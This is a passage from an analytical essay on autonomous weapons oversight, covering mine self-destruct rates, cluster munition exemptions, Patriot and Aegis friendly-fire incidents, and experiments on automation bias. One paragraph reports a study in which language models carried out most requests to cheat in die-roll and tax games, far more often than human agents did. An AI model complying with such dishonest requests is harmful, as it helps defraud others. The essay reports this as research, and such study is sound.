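The Kuwaiti result was far worse than the Pentagon's rate but may have been within the treaty's 30-day limit, although that limit did not yet exist. We cannot be sure, because GAO could not get figures for the other six sectors. If each had contained as many duds, the total would have been about 12% of the mines used. But some of the duds may never have become active, and the treaty does not count those. Also, only 1,026 of the 1,977 duds were anti-personnel mines, the kind the limits cover.

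Nobody established how many of the duds could still work as mines after 120 days, so the stricter limit is even harder to check. Former employees of the contractor told GAO they believed they had seen duds explode by themselves more than a year after the war.

The Pentagon tested almost 67,000 self-destructing mines on proving grounds over 14 years and reported that none remained live. If those tests were representative, the true failure rate was very probably below one in 22,000, well within the treaty's limit of one in 1,000. But Army manuals warn that the mines are less reliable on sand, snow, hillsides and hard surfaces. Even a simple timer that performs well on a test range can therefore do much worse in a desert.

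### What the timer leaves to the commander

The Pentagon still has great confidence in these features. In 2020, officials put the chance of an anti-personnel mine staying active past its set period at 6 in 1 million, according to The Washington Times (2020). A December 2025 memorandum from the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, says that mines pose no long-term hazard if they self-destruct or self-neutralise and also have a back-up that deactivates them. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* reports that the new policy removed geographic limits on landmine use and let regional commanders decide where and when to use self-destructing mines.

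A few months later, photographs from a residential area near the Iranian city of Shiraz appeared to show American anti-tank mines from the Gator system, which scatters them from aircraft. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that four munitions experts had identified the mines and that the United States is the only party in the war known to have the system. US Central Command declined to comment when CBS News asked about them. Human Rights Watch's *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026) asked the Pentagon whether it had used the mines and whether it had investigated reported civilian deaths.

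The Gator mine is supposed to explode when a large vehicle disturbs its magnetic field, but an adviser at Human Rights Watch told CBS News that other vehicles could set it off. A self-destruct timer limits how long the danger lasts, but even a perfect one would not help a family that drove over a mine on the first day. Somebody still has to decide whether to put the mines near a village.

The protocol leaves that decision to people, who must follow the usual rules on distinction and proportionality. They must also take feasible precautions, which means considering fences, warning signs, alternative weapons and the effect on local civilians for as long as the minefield lasts. The protocol sets no numerical standard for any of these duties.

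### The exemption for sensor-fuzed munitions

The Convention on Cluster Munitions, which states adopted in 2008, bans weapons that scatter small explosive submunitions over an area. It comes closer than the mine protocol to regulating how a weapon finds its target. The treaty text in *Definition of cluster munition and related terms* (2010), on the British government's legislation website, exempts a munition that meets all five of these criteria:

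1. It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
2. Each submunition weighs more than 4 kg.
3. Each is designed to "detect and engage a single target object".
4. Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
5. Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

Meeting four of the five is not enough, as the Cluster Munition Coalition's *What is a cluster bomb?* explains.

Negotiators had sensor-fuzed munitions in mind, such as Germany's SMArt 155 and the French-Swedish BONUS. Each is an artillery shell that releases two submunitions above the target area. Each submunition spins as it falls, scanning the ground with infrared and other sensors. If it detects something matching the profile of an armoured vehicle, it fires a metal slug down through the roof. It self-destructs if it finds no match.

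The gunner chooses the area and the submunition selects the vehicle, so these shells arguably count as autonomous weapons. But each submunition searches only a few hectares for seconds, while the munition in the earlier example searches 10,000 hectares for two hours. The gunner therefore needs to know much less about what might drive into the area.

A tester can count the submunitions, weigh them and check that the electronics are there. But none of the criteria sets a maximum failure rate, so a submunition whose self-destruction mechanism often failed would still meet the requirement to have one. A state could object that such a weapon defeats the purpose of the exemption, because the treaty states that the five features are meant to avoid indiscriminate effects and the risks from unexploded submunitions.

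The Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2019) cites experts who say that self-destruction reduces the number of unexploded submunitions but does not eliminate them. The benefit also disappears if an army fires older, less reliable cluster munitions into the same area. The limit of nine submunitions applies to each shell, so a battery could fire 50 BONUS shells, releasing 100 submunitions, and still comply.

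China, Russia and South Korea complain instead that the standard is too hard to meet, and say they cannot afford to replace all their submunitions with "smart" ones. The limit on numbers applies regardless of accuracy, so it also excludes some weapons with good sensors. The American CBU-105 bomb works on much the same principle as the European shells, but it exceeds the limit because it releases 40 small warheads from ten canisters.

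The third criterion matters most for autonomous weapons but is also the weakest. It requires the submunition to detect a "target object" but does not require that object to be a lawful target. A submunition that reliably detected and destroyed a single civilian bus would meet it. Ukraine has fired both European shells at Russian vehicles since 2022, but there appear to be no public figures on how often they hit the wrong vehicles.

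### Whether a treaty could set a limit for targets

States could agree on numerical standards for mines because it is easy to check whether a timer has worked. A tester can lay 1,000 mines, return after 120 days and count the ones that still function. A tester can check a code lock just as easily by entering a wrong code and seeing whether the lock opens.

These limits also suited the militaries that accepted them. Timers let an army advance over ground it has mined, if the timers work and somebody records where the mines are. In 1991, according to GAO, American units drove through Gator minefields that nobody had told them about. Militaries also benefit from accurate target recognition, because a weapon that mistakes cars for tanks wastes ammunition and may hit its own side. But they would be reluctant to accept a limit that made their weapons pass up many real targets.

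Setting a numerical standard for lawfulness would be much harder, because an object's status can depend on "the circumstances ruling at the time", as the mine protocol puts it. A bus that carries soldiers in the morning and schoolchildren in the afternoon looks the same on a test range, so a tester could not mark the weapon's classification of it right or wrong.

A treaty could instead limit how often weapons misidentify targets. A rule modeled on the mine protocol might require manufacturers to design a weapon so that no more than one in 1,000 civilian vehicles matches its target profile in specified terrain. To be 95% confident that a weapon met this limit, testers would have to show it about 3,000 representative civilian vehicles without a match.

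Such a rule could greatly increase the share of passed objects that are lawful targets. In the earlier invented example, with ten lawful targets among 1,000 objects, the classifier passed an average of 9.5 lawful targets and 19.8 other objects, a lawful share of 32%. A classifier that met the new limit for all the other objects would pass about one of them, raising the lawful share to about 91%.

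States would have to agree on the test vehicles and terrain, keep the test images secret so that manufacturers could not train their software on them, and repeat the tests after each significant software update. The gap between results on the proving ground and in Kuwait suggests that states should set the limit well below the error rate they would accept in battle, especially since a classifier is probably more sensitive to its surroundings than a timer.

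The rule would work best alongside the ICRC's proposal in Geneva to restrict autonomous weapons to attacking objects such as tanks and warships, whose status rarely changes. Even then, a weapon could pass the test and still strike a tank whose crew was surrendering, or one parked beside a clinic. Commanders would have to decide whether the weapon was suitable for that area, as they already must with mines.

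## Air defence systems that fire on pre-set rules

Besides trials on a test range, the wartime record of weapons that apply targeting rules can show how often those rules fail. Air defence systems have the longest such record. They compare each object on their radar with stored conditions and, in automatic mode, fire at whatever matches unless somebody stops them. *Meaning-less Human Control* catalogues 28 air defence systems, which at least 60 states have operated. Many of the short-range ones reportedly need only about six seconds to detect a target and fire at it, which leaves an operator very little time to stop them.

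These systems have stopped attacks, but they have also killed allied airmen and airline passengers. In some cases the crew trusted the computer when it had mislabelled an aircraft. In the deadliest American case, people misread correct data from the computer.

### Aegis doctrine statements

Aegis, the combat system on many American warships, can follow more than 100 objects at once by radar and keeps a record of each, called a track. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a paper for the US Naval War College, describes how a crew sets it up. Before a deployment, the crew obtains the characteristics of likely threats in the region. Operators then enter "doctrine statements", which are if-then rules for classifying tracks. The conditions can include an object's position, altitude, course and speed, and whether it is in the air, on the surface or underwater. They can also include its reply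 to an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically.

Aegis follows pre-set rules called doctrine statements. In a hypothetical example, one statement classifies anything in the air as an enemy missile if it is within 30 km, flying low, approaching at more than 800 km/h and not answering identification friend or foe (IFF) signals. Another orders the ship to fire at any enemy missile within 20 km. Each rule seems reasonable alone, but under both, the ship would shoot down a friendly jet flying low and fast towards it with a broken IFF set. Operators told Montgomery that they did not fully trust Aegis, partly because they did not understand how its doctrine statements interact.

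Aegis can detect a target and fire on it without human intervention while the crew watches. But the Navy normally requires a person to approve the shot, and a keyed Fire Inhibit Switch can disable the missile launchers. According to Montgomery, naval officers see the use of lethal force as the captain's decision. They also know that turbulent air and coastlines can make a radar show objects that don't exist or miss ones that do. The radar's error rate is classified.

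The switch is a simple hardware interlock that protects other people from the ship's mistakes but makes the ship easier to sink. A missile flying at three times the speed of sound covers about a kilometre every second. If the radar first detects it 25 km away, the crew has less than 25 seconds to recognise it, get approval and destroy it. Montgomery argues that relying on human approval is becoming more dangerous as such missiles spread.

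### The Patriot's automatic mode

The US Army's ground-based Patriot system entered service in 1984. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes its semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and its automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator halts it. The operator can also abort the missile in flight.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked with the Patriot for more than 35 years. One of the manufacturer's engineers told him that the logic of the Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Large risks were acceptable in Safeguard because the alternative was a nuclear explosion. The Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there may be many friendly aircraft. Hawley says its automatic mode is mostly all or nothing, giving operators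 few points at which to influence the decision to fire.

The Army initially told crews not to use that mode. It changed its approach in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrived too fast for a person to direct each step of the response. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in that war. No friendly aircraft was hit, and he believes this made the Army complacent.

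### A Tornado that matched the profile of a missile

On the night of March 22, 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), reports that as the Tornado began descending towards its base, its flight path matched the stored profile of an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery's screen showed such a missile coming straight at it. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and received no reply.

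The crew had about one minute to decide and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

The inquiry found that the profile was far too broad because it covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide instead of the known threat from Iraq. The published summary does not name the people who chose it. Their judgment was about missiles in general, and the crew applied it to an aircraft those people had probably never considered.

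A missing IFF reply was also weak evidence of an enemy. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF set had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery could use the encrypted IFF code, but nobody had loaded a simpler code that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry thought this made the accident more likely. It is unclear how much the simpler code would have helped, since a power failure might have stopped the Tornado from replying to either code.

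The battery also lacked its communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation because the crew was working alone, not because the weapon was operating without them. With a fuller picture of the airspace, the crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado.

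US Central Command's investigation, reported in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), also found that the crew had followed procedures and the rules of engagement. Central Command officials attributed the misidentification to the failed IFF set. The British inquiry explains it better because its eight contributory factors include the profile and the rules of engagement themselves, and a crew can't correct faulty rules by following them.

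### The order that released an F/A-18's killer

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted an extra check before the Patriot fired again. According to Hawley, they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. This was an interlock, because the computer could select a target but could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready.

The system then showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars. The officer directing the batteries from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare for an attack, but he either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The computer's other conditions for firing were already met, so the first available launcher fired.

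The Patriot missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. According to Hawley, the missile was searching for its target with its own seeker and found the jet instead, so the jet never matched a targeting rule. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, says the system identified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. The board's full report is classified, so outsiders cannot tell which account is correct, but Hawley's is more detailed.

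Neither account gives the number of seconds the officer had. An Army board recommended reprimanding him for not aborting the missile after launch, when the board thought he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley considers this unfair hindsight. The officer made a mistake, but the system's designers and commanders had created a situation in which "get ready" meant "fire". Designers need to make clear what will happen when somebody releases an interlock.

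### The F-16 that attacked a Patriot radar

In the third incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery, but nobody was hurt. The Defense Science Board says only that the pilot's side believed the battery was an enemy missile system. Montgomery, relying on press reports, adds that the Patriot's radar had locked on to the F-16 and that the F-16 destroyed the radar.

This case is much less well documented than the other two. Montgomery says the Patriot's radar misidentified coalition aircraft in all three incidents, but neither account establishes which stored condition the F-16 met or how long its pilot had to decide. The Patriot did not fire, but the F-16's pilot did, thinking a missile was about to be launched. A wrong classification can therefore be dangerous even when an interlock prevents the system from acting on it.

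### Two mistakes in 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board considered the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage or deaths. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

Patriots therefore shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 flights. That rate is low, but there were so few enemy missiles that two of the 11 engagements, or 18%, were against the wrong target or no real target. The same effect appears in the earlier invented example, in which a fairly accurate classifier mostly passes the wrong objects. The board estimated that Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a tiny error rate could cause a tragedy.

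The board found three main shortfalls:

- The encrypted IFF system performed very poorly, as it already had in many training exercises.
- Air defence units did not share enough information, so a battery could be "very much alone".
- The Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not a sky crowded with friendly aircraft.

It recommended giving operators more oversight and control. The Air Force had already gone further during the war. After the F/A-18 was lost, it barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. According to Hawley, ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to obtain that permission, so the order effectively took the Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came, so the order's effect on missile defence was never tested.

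### Training a crew to doubt the computer

Giving operators more control helps only if they can use it. Hawley writes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". US air defences were supposed to operate under "positive human control", but he says nobody clearly defined the phrase and it had little effect in practice. This is a discouraging precedent for relying on the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

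An Army general described operating the Patriot system as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. After the 1991 war, the Army used less experienced Patriot crews and gave them less training. Its own board of inquiry later criticised the training for emphasising "rote drills" over critical thinking. A crew could pass by carrying out the steps correctly without learning when the computer was likely to be wrong.

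Hawley had warned in 1992 about the Army's use of automation, so he might see the accidents as proof that he was right. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also found that crews were trained to trust the system. His explanation is convincing for the Tornado, because the crew had a minute and a reason to wait. Better training might also have reminded the officer in the F/A-18 case what his order would do.

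The Army later added similar incidents to its training and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. In 2017, Hawley still thought that training was too short and that soldiers changed jobs before they became proficient. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the test script. He also doubts that even well-trained people can reliably supervise a highly automated weapon, because they have to stay alert for hours and then understand an unusual situation almost immediately.

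Some problems start during design, before a crew uses the system. Hawley says the Pentagon usually fixes a weapon's requirements early and tests it with operators late, when there is little time or money for a redesign. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from an American policy group, likewise argues that the main risks come from design rather than from operators. The overly broad missile profile supports this view. But crews would still need training after any redesign, because someone has to choose the right mode for the conditions in the airspace.

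Hawley does not oppose automatic modes. When many missiles arrive at once, an operator who checks each one may let some through. But an automatic mode that is prudent during a missile barrage can be reckless an hour later, when friendly aircraft are returning to base. Choosing the mode therefore takes judgment, and commanders need to reconsider their choice as conditions change.

### The airliner over the Gulf

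On July 3, 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had the Aegis combat system, but its captain made the decision to fire. *Meaning-less Human Control* reconstructs the incident.

The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airport that military aircraft also used. A year earlier, an Iraqi jet had hit another American warship, the USS Stark, with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. The Navy had then given captains more freedom to fire first. The crew of the Vincennes mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. They sent warnings and read the lack of reply as a sign of hostility, but the airliner's pilots were probably not listening to the channels the ship used.

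The captain also heard that the aircraft was descending towards his ship, although Aegis had correctly recorded that it was climbing. The confusion probably arose because Aegis had given the airliner a new track number, and its old one, 4474, now belonged to a US Navy plane that was landing on an aircraft carrier. The captain did not know about the change. About four minutes passed between the airliner's appearance on radar and his decision to fire.

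The Vincennes case is strong evidence that a person's decision at the moment of the strike is not always safer than a rule. The captain had roughly four times as long to decide as the crew that shot down the Tornado, and still made a far deadlier mistake. A check that blocked shots at climbing aircraft might have saved the airliner, if it used the right track. But the ship would still have shot it down under a rule to fire at any fast, approaching aircraft that ignored warnings.

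The captain of the USS Sides, a nearby frigate without Aegis, made the right decision that day. He received the same radar data through a link but did not fire, because the aircraft was not behaving like a fighter. His specialists identified its civilian transponder code almost as the Vincennes launched its missiles.

In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), Robert Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, blames the disaster on overloaded commanders and suggests that better automation might have prevented it. He also cites an analysis of the war in Afghanistan that found that misidentified targets caused about half of the civilian casualties US forces were responsible for, and that people made most of those errors. This does not show that machines would have done better, because people also made most of the decisions. *Machine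 Failing* (2024) traces both the Vincennes and the Patriot accidents to flaws in how the military buys and develops software. The changed track number supports that view.

No single remedy would clearly have prevented all three fatal shots:

| Possible remedy | Tornado | F/A-18 | Iran Air 655 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A narrower targeting rule | Probably | Perhaps, if it had rejected the false track | Only as a block on the captain's order |
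| Better identification signals | Yes | Probably not, if the track was never the jet | Yes, if the crew had recognised the civilian code in time |
| More time to decide | Probably, as its flight path would have changed | Perhaps, if the officer had realised what was happening | Probably, given what the Sides found |

### Friendly fire and lost links since 2024

In the best-documented recent case, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 in December 2024. According to *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025), the Navy's investigation, published a year later, found that a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment contributed to the mistake. Those findings resemble the ones from 2003, but they do not establish that a doctrine statement caused the shot.

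Cases from the war in Iran are less clear. Abraham (2026), in *Iran war*, counts four US fighter jets lost to apparent friendly fire. Phillips (2026), in *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft*, reports that an American F-16 went down in the Middle East on December 4, 2026, after what the military called "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft, and that the pilot ejected. The military has confirmed the basic facts, but the incident provides almost no evidence about pre-set rules so far, because it involved an aircraft rather than a ground or ship defence and is too recent for a full inquiry.

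Evidence is weaker still for drones in Ukraine that complete an attack after losing their link. For example, no public inquiry appears to have reconstructed a strike by Russia's V2U as the British reconstructed the loss of the Tornado. Investigators would need to know whether a pilot had picked the target before the link failed, and a video of the explosion might not show that.

### Missing numbers and different surroundings

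These cases are a poor basis for estimating how often pre-set rules fail. *Meaning-less Human Control* notes that manufacturers and defence ministries are unlikely to publish failed tests. They also keep most rules of engagement secret, so outsiders may know that a system has an automatic mode but not how often crews use it. Researchers tend to study the most famous disasters, which are not a representative sample.

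The number of engagements is also very small. If Patriots had shot down one more friendly aircraft in 2003, the share of mistaken engagements would have risen from 18% to 25%. That war is unusual in having a public count of correct engagements, but even there, no one has published how often a crew correctly overruled the computer, or how often the computer correctly held fire on something a frightened person would have shot at. Without both figures, these cases can't show whether people or stored rules make fewer mistakes. Experiments can compare the two more directly, although they cannot reproduce the fear and confusion of a battle.

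Even a good record in air defence would be weak evidence about the loitering munition, which searches the ground with no crew beside it. After the 1991 war, the United States developed a weapon much more like it, the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System. According to Work, the system could search about 160 square kilometres for mobile missile launchers and destroy anything that matched its library of targets. It passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders feared that it would hit the wrong things, especially if it searched a larger area or for longer. A data link could have let an operator intervene, but it would have added cost and given an enemy something to attack. The Pentagon never fielded the weapon.

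## Experiments on people who approve strikes or write rules in advance

An interlock either refers a doubtful case to an officer during the mission or applies a rule that officers wrote beforehand. Researchers have studied these two kinds of decision in separate experiments. Some experiments gave people a machine's advice about a target and counted how often they followed wrong advice. Others asked people to program a machine in advance and compared the results with what people did when acting for themselves. Most of the volunteers were civilians, and most of the programming experiments were games played for small rewards.

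### Advice on identifying aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn 2023; journal version 2024) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military task. Horowitz is the former Pentagon official responsible for updating Directive 3000.09. In the experiment, 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, each person did ten real rounds, with 10 or 7 seconds to identify each aircraft. In most rounds, an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and the participant could change their answer.

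People changed their answers 23% of the time, and did so more often in the harder rounds. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do.

Switching was sometimes the right choice, though, because some of the advice was correct. In the practice rounds, the volunteers were right only about 53% of the time, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to consider advice.

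In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Army academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison used only the easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the AI's advice against a printed guide.

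The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. These rates include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

It is unclear why the cadets did better than the public. West Point teaches its cadets about AI, but it also selects them, and they took the test three years after the public did. They were also much better at the task from the start, getting 77% correct in practice compared with the public's 52%. Adjusting for practice scores helps, but it can't separate the effect of military training from the effect of choosing a military career.

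Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which they call algorithm aversion. This figure is probably misleading, because it seems to include cadets who were right from the start, received AI advice that agreed with them and kept their answer. Kahn and colleagues say they kept only trials in which the AI contradicted the cadet's first answer. But they count 516 trials, close to the 524 expected for AI advice of any kind, given 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and a four-in-nine chance of AI advice in every round. The experiment is decent evidence that cadets can resist bad advice, but it provides little evidence of how often they reject good advice.

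### A robot that disagreed at random

People deferred to the machine far more often in two simulated drone missions described in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Volunteers saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol. The volunteers said which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot agreed or disagreed at random, and the volunteers never learned whether their answers were right.

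| Result | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision on firing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the online experiment, people whom the robot contradicted did worse than chance, even though it had warned them that it could make mistakes. The robot's appearance made little difference. People changed their minds 65.1% of the time with a machine that only displayed text and 67.9% of the time with a talking humanoid.

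Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task does not resemble real targeting, and they recommend repeating the work with soldiers and police officers. The cadet experiment partly does so, and its results are much more encouraging. But the cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, whereas Holbrook's volunteers had to rely on their memory of a brief flash. The volunteers could look at the final image for as long as they liked, but it no longer contained the information they needed. The cadets' better results might therefore be due as much to having a guide to check as to their training.

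People seem more suspicious of a machine's advice when the question is openly moral. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical decisions in the military, participants often doubted that a computer could understand right and wrong. None of those with a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly. But people may not notice when they defer to a machine, or may not admit it, so their comments are weaker evidence than a count of how often they changed their answers.

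### Programming a machine beforehand

Deciding in advance can change what people decide. Celso de Melo of the US Army Research Laboratory and two colleagues tested this with 1,225 volunteers in *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (2019). The volunteers faced a choice between their own comfort and a shared benefit: whether to turn off a car's air conditioning to save energy. Some decided as they drove, and others programmed an autonomous car beforehand. The programmers were more likely to turn it off, however selfish or generous they considered themselves, according to Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?*

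Four more experiments followed up on this result. Cosmos' *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition* reports that programming made short-term rewards less important to people. The effect persisted when people could reprogram the car during the game, and it appeared in an abstract game without cars. One of the researchers, Jonathan Gratch, had expected people to become more selfish, according to the Army Research Laboratory's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making* (2019). The same team had already found, in four studies, that people behaved more fairly when they bargained through a programmed agent (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, *Social Decisions and Fairness Change When People's Interests Are Represented by Autonomous Agents*, 2018).

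*The Influence of Automation and Culture on Human Cooperation* also found more cooperation among people who programmed a vehicle in advance. Another test used a system that made a first decision, which people could then change. The more cooperative the system was at first, the more cooperative people's final decisions were. This is a reason to worry about default settings, because staff who start with a loose target profile and adjust it may end up with a looser one than staff who start with a strict profile.

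Well-meaning people can also program a machine that produces a bad result. For *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) put 460 people into groups of four. Each person had 40 tokens, and over ten rounds the group had to contribute at least 80 to a common fund. If it fell short, its members had a 50% chance of losing whatever they had kept. Some people chose their contributions round by round, while others programmed an agent at the start and could not change it until the game was over.

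When players could contribute only 0, 2 or 4 tokens in a round, groups that wrote programs in advance contributed more than groups that played live, but they did not reach the target significantly more often. When players could also contribute 1 or 3 tokens, the live groups reached the target 91% of the time and did significantly better than the programmers. Terrucha and colleagues attribute many of the near misses to imprecise programs that nobody could correct during the game.

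The programmers then had a second chance. With three choices, their groups' average payment fell from about 92 tokens to 79.85, almost exactly the target of 80. But that average can include many groups that fell short, and a group that paid 78 ran the same risk of loss as one that paid nothing. A targeting rule can likewise fail in many individual cases if its writers tune it to perform well on average.

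### Cheating through a machine

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports the most troubling results about delegation. Volunteers saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by lying. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had to give the job to a simple machine. In the second, with 801 people, those offered a machine could choose whether to use it. About half did, and their results were very similar to those in the first study.

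The table gives the approximate share of people who chose complete honesty in both studies. The last column adds a comparison with the loitering munition from the earlier example.

| How people gave their instructions | Honest | Nearest equivalent for the munition |
|---|---|---|
| Reported each roll themselves | 95% | An officer decides on each strike |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | 75% | A ban on strikes within 500 metres of a listed site |
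| Chose examples for the machine to learn from | 50% | Choosing the images that train the classifier |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | 15% | Choosing the score at which the munition may strike |

People who wrote explicit rules had to state the lie, for example by telling the machine to report a one as a six, while people with a dial could ask for more profit without telling it to lie. Köbis and colleagues argue that using the dial therefore feels less like cheating. They found that explicit rules also reduced honesty, by more than they had expected.

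The dial figure probably exaggerates the difference. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so a person who picked a setting at random would have had about a 14% chance of being counted as honest. But when the researchers instead compared the reported numbers, their main findings held.

Köbis and colleagues also asked people to write instructions in ordinary language for either a human or a language model to carry out. In the die game, they found no good evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. But across this game and another about taxes, the language models carried out about 60% to 95% of the requests to cheat as much as possible, while human agents carried out only about 25% to 40%, even though obeying earned them money.

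Those models included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now far out of date, so the percentages may not apply to current models. The comparison still matters for interlocks because a person can refuse a wrongful order, while a chip with fixed rules cannot. An explicit ban on misreporting the rolls, placed at the end of the user's instructions, worked better than a general reminder about fairness and integrity. This suggests that if a military used a language model to check strikes, a ban on striking near schools would work better than an instruction to respect the law.

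### Why people might be both kinder and less honest

The two sets of results are compatible if distance from an act weakens more than one feeling. A driver in a hot car wants to cool down immediately, but feels that desire less when programming the car beforehand. In the die game, people could earn at most 60 cents, so they had little temptation to lie. Most people probably avoid lying because it feels wrong, and having a machine do it weakens that feeling. Distance would then make people behave better when temptation is the main danger, but worse when discomfort is the main thing restraining them.

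This explanation is plausible but untested, because none of these experiments varied both feelings in one game. Another possibility is that the car's programmers had to choose openly between comfort and the common good, without a dial that could obscure their choice. That cannot be the whole explanation, because honesty also fell among people who wrote explicit rules. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reviews the conflicting findings and concludes that the effect seems to depend on the situation.

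In war, both feelings can be strong. An officer who writes rules in the morning is not afraid of the tank and has not recently lost a friend to it, which should help. But the officer also won't see if the crew later stands on the hull with their hands up. Holbrook's volunteers were less likely to change an identification from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian, which the researchers interpreted as reluctance to kill even in a simulation. A person writing a rule about armoured vehicles in general may feel less of that reluctance.

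### From small rewards to the use of force

The percentages from these games should not be applied to commanders. Players in the car game share the benefits of saving energy and can respond to each other's selfishness, but a family living beside the tank is not a player and has no way to respond. Cooperation could even make that family less safe if it meant officers protected their own troops by accepting more risk to civilians. One of De Melo's military examples is whether a reconnaissance drone should serve its squad's immediate needs or the wider mission of the platoon, but the squad and platoon are on the same side.

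Adding physical harm to the story only partly solves the problem. *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* explains that most researchers use imaginary cases because they cannot ethically let volunteers injure anyone. Its own experiments vary the risk to drivers and pedestrians, but nobody gets hurt. Volunteers also usually decide alone, whereas a commander has lawyers, superiors and a record that investigators may read. These might make a commander more careful, or let everyone assume that somebody else has checked.

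The order of the results in the die game is more likely to carry over to targeting software than the percentages are, because the order depends on how clearly people have to state what they want, and targeting software also varies in this. The munition's strike threshold of 0.9 works much like the dial. An officer who lowers it to 0.8 to destroy more tanks never has to say that more ambulances may be hit. Planning software could make the choice explicit by showing the officer specific cases before launch, such as an armoured ambulance that scores 0.85, and asking whether the munition should strike. This would take little work, and engineers could test whether it changes the thresholds officers choose.

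### What an officer needs to do more than confirm

Automation bias can cancel most of the benefit of referring cases to a person. In the earlier invented example, a classifier passed an average of 9.5 lawful targets and 19.8 other objects. Suppose the munition refers all of them to an officer who, working alone, would judge 80% of each group correctly. The result depends heavily on how often the officer gives way when the machine disagrees:

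| How often the officer gives way | Lawful targets approved | Other objects approved | Lawful share of approved strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 7.6 | 4.0 | 66% |
| In one disagreement in ten | 7.8 | 5.5 | 58% |
| In two disagreements in three | 8.9 | 14.5 | 38% |
| Always | 9.5 | 19.8 | 32% |

The deference rate in the third row is close to that of Holbrook's online volunteers. At that rate, the officer barely improves on the classifier, although a record would show that a person had approved every strike.

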